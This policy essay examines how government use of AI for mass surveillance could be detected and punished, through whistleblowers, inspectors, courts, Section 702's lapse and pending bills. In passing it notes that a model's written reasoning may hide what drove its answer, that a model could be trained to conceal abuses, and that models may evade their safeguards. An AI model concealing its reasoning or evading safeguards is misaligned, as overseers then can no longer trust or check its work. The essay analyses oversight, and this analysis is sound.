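People who work on a secret programme can describe it to outsiders, who would otherwise have to guess what to ask for. Senator Wyden's revelations about purchases of Americans' data relied on such people, as did the first report on Mobile Fortify. US law gives insiders several official ways to report what they know, but none allows them to give classified information to a journalist, as Snowden did.

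| Who | Where they can report | Protection against reprisals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | An inspector general and, under certain conditions, the congressional intelligence committees | The law forbids punishing them through their job or security clearance | Complaints of reprisal generally stay inside the executive branch, not in court |
| Other civilian staff at the Pentagon | An inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers | They can appeal to an employment board and then to a court | The board generally cannot review the loss of a security clearance |
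| Employees of companies with Pentagon contracts | The Pentagon's inspector general, Congress, GAO, contract officials or certain managers at their own company | They can complain to the inspector general and later sue their employer | The law excludes work for intelligence agencies, and may not cover other-transaction agreements |

An OpenAI engineer working at a military command would probably fall into the last group. The law on military contractors protects her if she reasonably believes she has evidence of an abuse of authority or a legal violation related to the contract. But the law refers to contracts and grants, and the Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI companies were other-transaction agreements, so it may not cover her. If the government withdrew her clearance, suing her employer would not restore it.

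California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, offers her little more. It protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but defines those risks by deaths, serious injuries or at least a billion dollars of damage, so secret profiling of a city's residents would not normally qualify. California's general whistleblower law is broader, but it requires a reasonable belief that somebody broke the law. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the government may have an argument that the profiling is legal.

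An intelligence employee who takes the official route to Congress must report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees, so Congress should have it in about three weeks.

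A recent complaint took much longer. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that an intelligence official had filed it in May 2025 against Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. The inspector general's office judged the allegations against Gabbard not credible and could not reach a conclusion about others. The official could still take the complaint to Congress, but first needed instructions from Gabbard herself on how to do so securely.

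The official's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of stalling. Her office called the complaint baseless and said its unusually sensitive contents made it hard to handle. Senior members of Congress could not read a redacted version until February, more than eight months after the official filed it. The complaint may have had little merit, but a well-founded one could have met the same obstacle. Congress could fix this by giving the inspector general the power to issue the security instructions, with a deadline of a few days.

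### Fewer witnesses, more records

All these protections work only if somebody is there to see what happens. If AI replaces the officials who might refuse an unlawful order, as Forethought fears, it also removes people who might report one.

Suppose each person who knows about an illegal programme has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87 per cent if 200 people are involved, but 5 per cent if five are. A smaller staff also makes it easier to choose only people who will keep quiet. The real chances are probably much lower, and colleagues influence one another. SHAMROCK continued for almost 30 years although people at the NSA and three telegraph companies knew about it.

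Forethought also makes the counter-argument that AI leaves better records than people do. Officials can agree on something in an unrecorded conversation and later say they don't remember it. AI systems often write out their reasoning, and an inspector with the complete records of an automated office could follow every step from an order to its result.

That advantage is greatest for systems the inspector already knows about. An agency that fails to declare a system owns the system's records and can delete them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its answer. A human witness remembers the programme after the files are gone and can contact an inspector who has never heard of it. An agency could train a model to report abuses to an outside body, but it might equally train the model to stay silent.

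A government could automate the routine work but require at least two career officials from different offices to approve any analysis of a large number of residents. Each official would have to see the full request, know how to contact the inspector general and be able to refuse without losing their job. A determined leader could choose two compliant officials or ignore the rule. But the people who run the data centre, pay the supplier and maintain the software would still know the system existed, so the inspector general should make sure they know how to report it too.

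## What follows when a breach is found

Finding a breach does not in itself stop it or punish anyone. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years, but it left the warrants in force and did not order MI5 to delete anything. An agency that expects similar treatment for breaking a promise about AI has little reason to keep it, even if inspectors can read every log.

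### Why monitoring cannot replace a penalty

The simple model of deterrence between states also applies here. Breaking a rule is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery (p) times the penalty (L) is greater than the gain (G). In the table, an office values secret files on a city's residents at 10, in whatever units its managers use to weigh gains against penalties.

| Chance of discovery (p) | Penalty (L) | Expected penalty (p × L) | Does the office hold back? |
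|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | No |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | Yes |
| 40% | 1 | 0.4 | No |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | No |

Doubling the chance of discovery changes the office's decision when the penalty is 40, but when the penalty is 1, the office has a net gain of 9 even if discovery is certain. No amount of monitoring will therefore deter an office whose penalty is smaller than its gain.

Strictly, p is the chance that somebody discovers the breach and then acts on it. If inspectors find half of all breaches and one finding in five leads to a penalty, p is 10 per cent. Perfect detection would raise p to 20 per cent. Punishing four findings in five would raise it to 40 per cent without better detection.

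The model applies to people who break a rule on purpose. A penalty may make other staff more careful, but it cannot deter an analyst who does not know she is searching the wrong database.

### Who bears the penalty

A president might get a list of opponents from an unlawful order, while the official who carries it out might get only a good performance review. Officials are therefore the easiest people to deter, since losing a job or a security clearance would outweigh most of what they stand to gain.

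Penalties are harder to impose on senior officials. FISA makes it a crime for officials to intentionally carry out electronic surveillance without legal authority, but the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute and the president can pardon offenders. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI leaders, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, over illegal break-ins at the homes of friends and relatives of radicals. The judge fined them $5,000 and $3,500, and President Reagan pardoned them the next year.

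Taking money or powers from an agency harms both the agency and the people who rely on its lawful work. So does a supplier's decision to terminate a whole contract because of one office. Congress can also aim smaller penalties at particular officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft defence bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Losing a few trips matters little compared with the value of an unlawful programme, but this penalty does not require a prosecutor.

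The government as a whole pays mainly at elections, and only if voters hear about the breach in time.

### What the courts can do

People who think the government has spied on them must first show standing, meaning an injury that entitles them to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they expected the NSA to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against them because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". Some had paid to travel to meet their contacts in person, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. A resident who suspected that a model had profiled her would face the same problem, because the proof would be in the agency's log.

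The majority pointed out that the government must notify anyone against whom it uses Section 702 evidence in court, so some people would be able to challenge the law. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes one such case. The FBI arrested Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government revealed only afterwards that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance.

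The courts let him withdraw his plea. After a second plea and an appeal, a federal judge in New York ruled in 2025, about 14 years after the government searched for his communications, that it should have obtained a warrant. The searches had taken place over many months, so the government could not argue that it had lacked time to get one. But she refused to suppress the evidence, because agents in 2011 had followed procedures that the FISA court had approved and could not have known that they needed a warrant. The case was back before the appeals court in March 2026.

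Suppressing evidence penalizes the government only when it wants to use that evidence at trial. An office that profiles residents to decide whom to watch or whom to refuse a visa may never need to present its evidence in court.

Even if a plaintiff has standing, the government may invoke the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. Judges sometimes dismiss a whole case because they think it cannot proceed safely without that evidence. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the Wikimedia Foundation's challenge to the NSA's upstream collection had to be dismissed for this reason. FISA has a procedure for judges to examine secret surveillance evidence in private, but the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) that it does not displace the privilege, though Congress could change that by statute.

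Damages are rare too. The government once accidentally gave an Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, a secret document indicating it had been listening to the charity's calls. A judge awarded two of the charity's lawyers $20,400 each, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2012 because Congress had not agreed to let people sue the United States itself under that part of FISA. FISA's damages also apply to surveillance as the Act defines it, which probably does not include using AI to analyse data an agency has bought.

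The FISA court can act without a plaintiff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can order the government to fix any shortcomings before it grants yearly approval under Section 702. The court has usually preferred to narrow a programme, as Judge Walton did in 2009 when he barred the NSA from searching its telephone records without permission. In March 2026 the court renewed Section 702 surveillance in an opinion that, according to a letter from Wyden (2026) to other senators, found "major compliance problems". POGO, a group that monitors the government, says the opinion reportedly describes improper searches by staff of the FBI, the CIA and the NSA.

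A judge has good reason to hesitate before shutting down the whole programme. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. In the model, a refusal would be a very large L that the court is unlikely to impose. Barring one office from one tool would be a smaller penalty, but agencies would have more reason to expect it.

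### Congress and the lapse of Section 702

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a programme. In 2003 it imposed such a ban on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. Three years later, the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the work had continued under other names at the NSA. A funding ban therefore needs to describe the activity it forbids, and somebody has to check that the activity has stopped. Congress can also require reports, which make discovery more likely but are a weak penalty in themselves.

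The advantage of an expiry date is that the executive must ask for the power again. Section 702 was a good test of this in 2026. Congress had renewed it in 2024 for only two years, whereas earlier renewals had been more than five years apart. In *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, Marquis (2025) thought that the success of the 2024 reforms might persuade Congress to extend the law unchanged.

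Instead, lawmakers kept postponing the decision. They moved the deadline from 20 to 30 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House then passed a three-year renewal, the Senate declined to take it up, and both chambers agreed to another extension into June. Senator Wyden used the April deadline to bargain for the release of the FISA court's March opinion. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) says the deal would guarantee its declassification within 15 days. But the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee could only write to the administration and ask. In June, the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) published a letter complaining that the administration was ignoring the request. By then Wyden had let the extension through, and the opinion is still secret.

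Attempts at a longer renewal failed in June. Seven Republican senators joined Democrats in blocking one on 5 June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another, which needed a two-thirds majority, by 198–218. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against it, including Thomas Massie, who demanded a warrant requirement for searches on US citizens.

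Improper searches were only part of the reason for the lapse. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats also objected to Bill Pulte's appointment. The American Prospect (2026) says that President Trump wanted Congress to attach the SAVE Act, an unrelated voter registration bill.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but surveillance continued under court orders already in force. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had explained this in response to claims that collection would "go dark". Companies must still hand over messages, and the FISA court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. In effect, the agencies received nine months' notice that they would lose this power, and Congress could still cancel that penalty.

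Congress may still reverse the lapse of Section 702. Sledge reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to renew the law before the newly elected Congress takes office. Wyden wants major reforms first, and told Sledge he had never felt so close to achieving them. One plan is to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community. More than 25 civil society groups objected to this plan in a letter on 12 November. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and the law had still not been renewed in early December.

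So the expiry date gave reformers leverage, but they have not yet won a warrant requirement. The threat was also hard to target, because Congress could withdraw only the whole power. A law on government AI could instead end only the offending office's permission to use a model on residents' records after an inspector confirmed a breach.

### Bills that would turn the promises into law

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that only legislation can bind the government after it switches suppliers or a new president takes office. Several senators have tried to write such limits into law, and the table shows where their efforts stood in early December 2026.

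| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Ban the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, among other uses | In the Senate committee's defence bill, according to Slotkin; no final text known |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans | Introduced in June without cosponsors |
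| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain | Passed the House in April 2024; the Senate never voted on it |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Banks and Gillibrand) | Make large AI contractors report security risks to the Pentagon | Proposed in the Senate; reported in October 2026 |

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill has come closest to becoming law. Her office's *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026) lists domestic mass surveillance as one of three uses of AI that the bill would prohibit. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, she said that her bill's inclusion in the initial text of the defence bill was a sign of bipartisan agreement. But she voted against the defence bill as a whole in committee for other reasons.

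According to POGO (2026), the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, and a motion to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed by 50 to 46. Negotiators from both chambers can still combine the two versions, and they could drop Slotkin's limits when they do.

Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her own bill as amendments, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). In March, Adam Schiff was also drafting limits on AI surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). In their November letter, the civil society groups asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data from brokers to avoid warrants, but Congress still has not passed such a law.

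The Banks–Gillibrand bill is a check on AI companies rather than on the Pentagon. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it applies to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department, for example, who has access to their model weights and whether a model has evaded its safeguards. They would also have to report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours and serious flaws within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

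Under the duties Vincent describes, information goes from the companies to the Pentagon, and none of it would tell an outsider how the Pentagon itself uses the models. Congress could apply the same deadline to agencies, requiring them to notify their inspector general and the relevant committees within 72 hours of discovering that their staff had used a model on residents in a forbidden way.

### Telling the public

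The executive decides what is classified, so an agency that breaks its promise can often keep the public from learning about it. A useful announcement would reveal few secrets. It could state which rule the agency broke, how many people's records were involved, how long the breach lasted, and what happened to the data and the officials responsible. It could leave out names, sources and the purpose of the operation. The agency might also need to delay the announcement to avoid alerting a suspect, so a law could allow 60 days and let a judge grant extensions.

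Congress can publish classified information over the executive's objection, but seldom does. Under a 1976 Senate resolution, the intelligence committee can vote to release such information. If the president objects within five days, the full Senate can decide. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to overrule a president.

The Constitution protects individual members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, although their colleagues can discipline them. In November 1975 Senator Church read out his committee's findings on SHAMROCK at a public hearing over the Ford administration's objections. Wyden, by contrast, did not publicly correct Clapper's answer in 2013.

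An inspector could make a finding harder to suppress by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it on the day it is signed. Outsiders would learn only that a sealed finding existed, but reporters and lawmakers could keep asking for it. Where possible, the agency should also tell the people whose records it misused. Those people would then have evidence of their own injury, which the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked.

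### Severe penalties and honest reporting

Raising the penalty, L, does not always help, because a severe penalty can discourage an agency that discovers its own breach from reporting it. If the penalty is 100 and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else will find the breach, an agency that stays silent faces an expected penalty of 30. It does better to confess only if the penalty for confessing is below 30. Doubling the full penalty to 200 raises the expected penalty for silence to 60, but if agencies that confess also receive the full penalty, they face a penalty of 200.

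Severe penalties can also make staff avoid lawful work, as some FBI officials feared when their colleagues talked of "FISA jail".

The usual way to encourage reporting is to be lenient with people who promptly report their own mistakes. American pilots have had such a scheme since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule can send a confidential report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. If the pilot does so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. The scheme makes it harder for the regulator to punish careless pilots, but it brings in reports of dangers that might otherwise stay hidden.

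For government AI, leniency should cover honest mistakes that an agency reports within a few days of noticing them. MI5 accepts that it should have told its inspector in 2016 about the failings it reported in 2019, so that report would not have qualified. The agency should also have to delete the data and anything the model produced from it. Otherwise it could profile residents on purpose, confess, and still gain if the files it kept were worth 40 to it and the reduced penalty were 25.

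Deleting the data does not make officials forget the names they have read, so a deliberate breach should carry the full penalty even if the agency reports it. A junior employee who reports a superior's order could still receive leniency. Someone outside the agency must decide whether a breach was deliberate and whether it was reported promptly, because the agency could otherwise describe every breach as an honest mistake.
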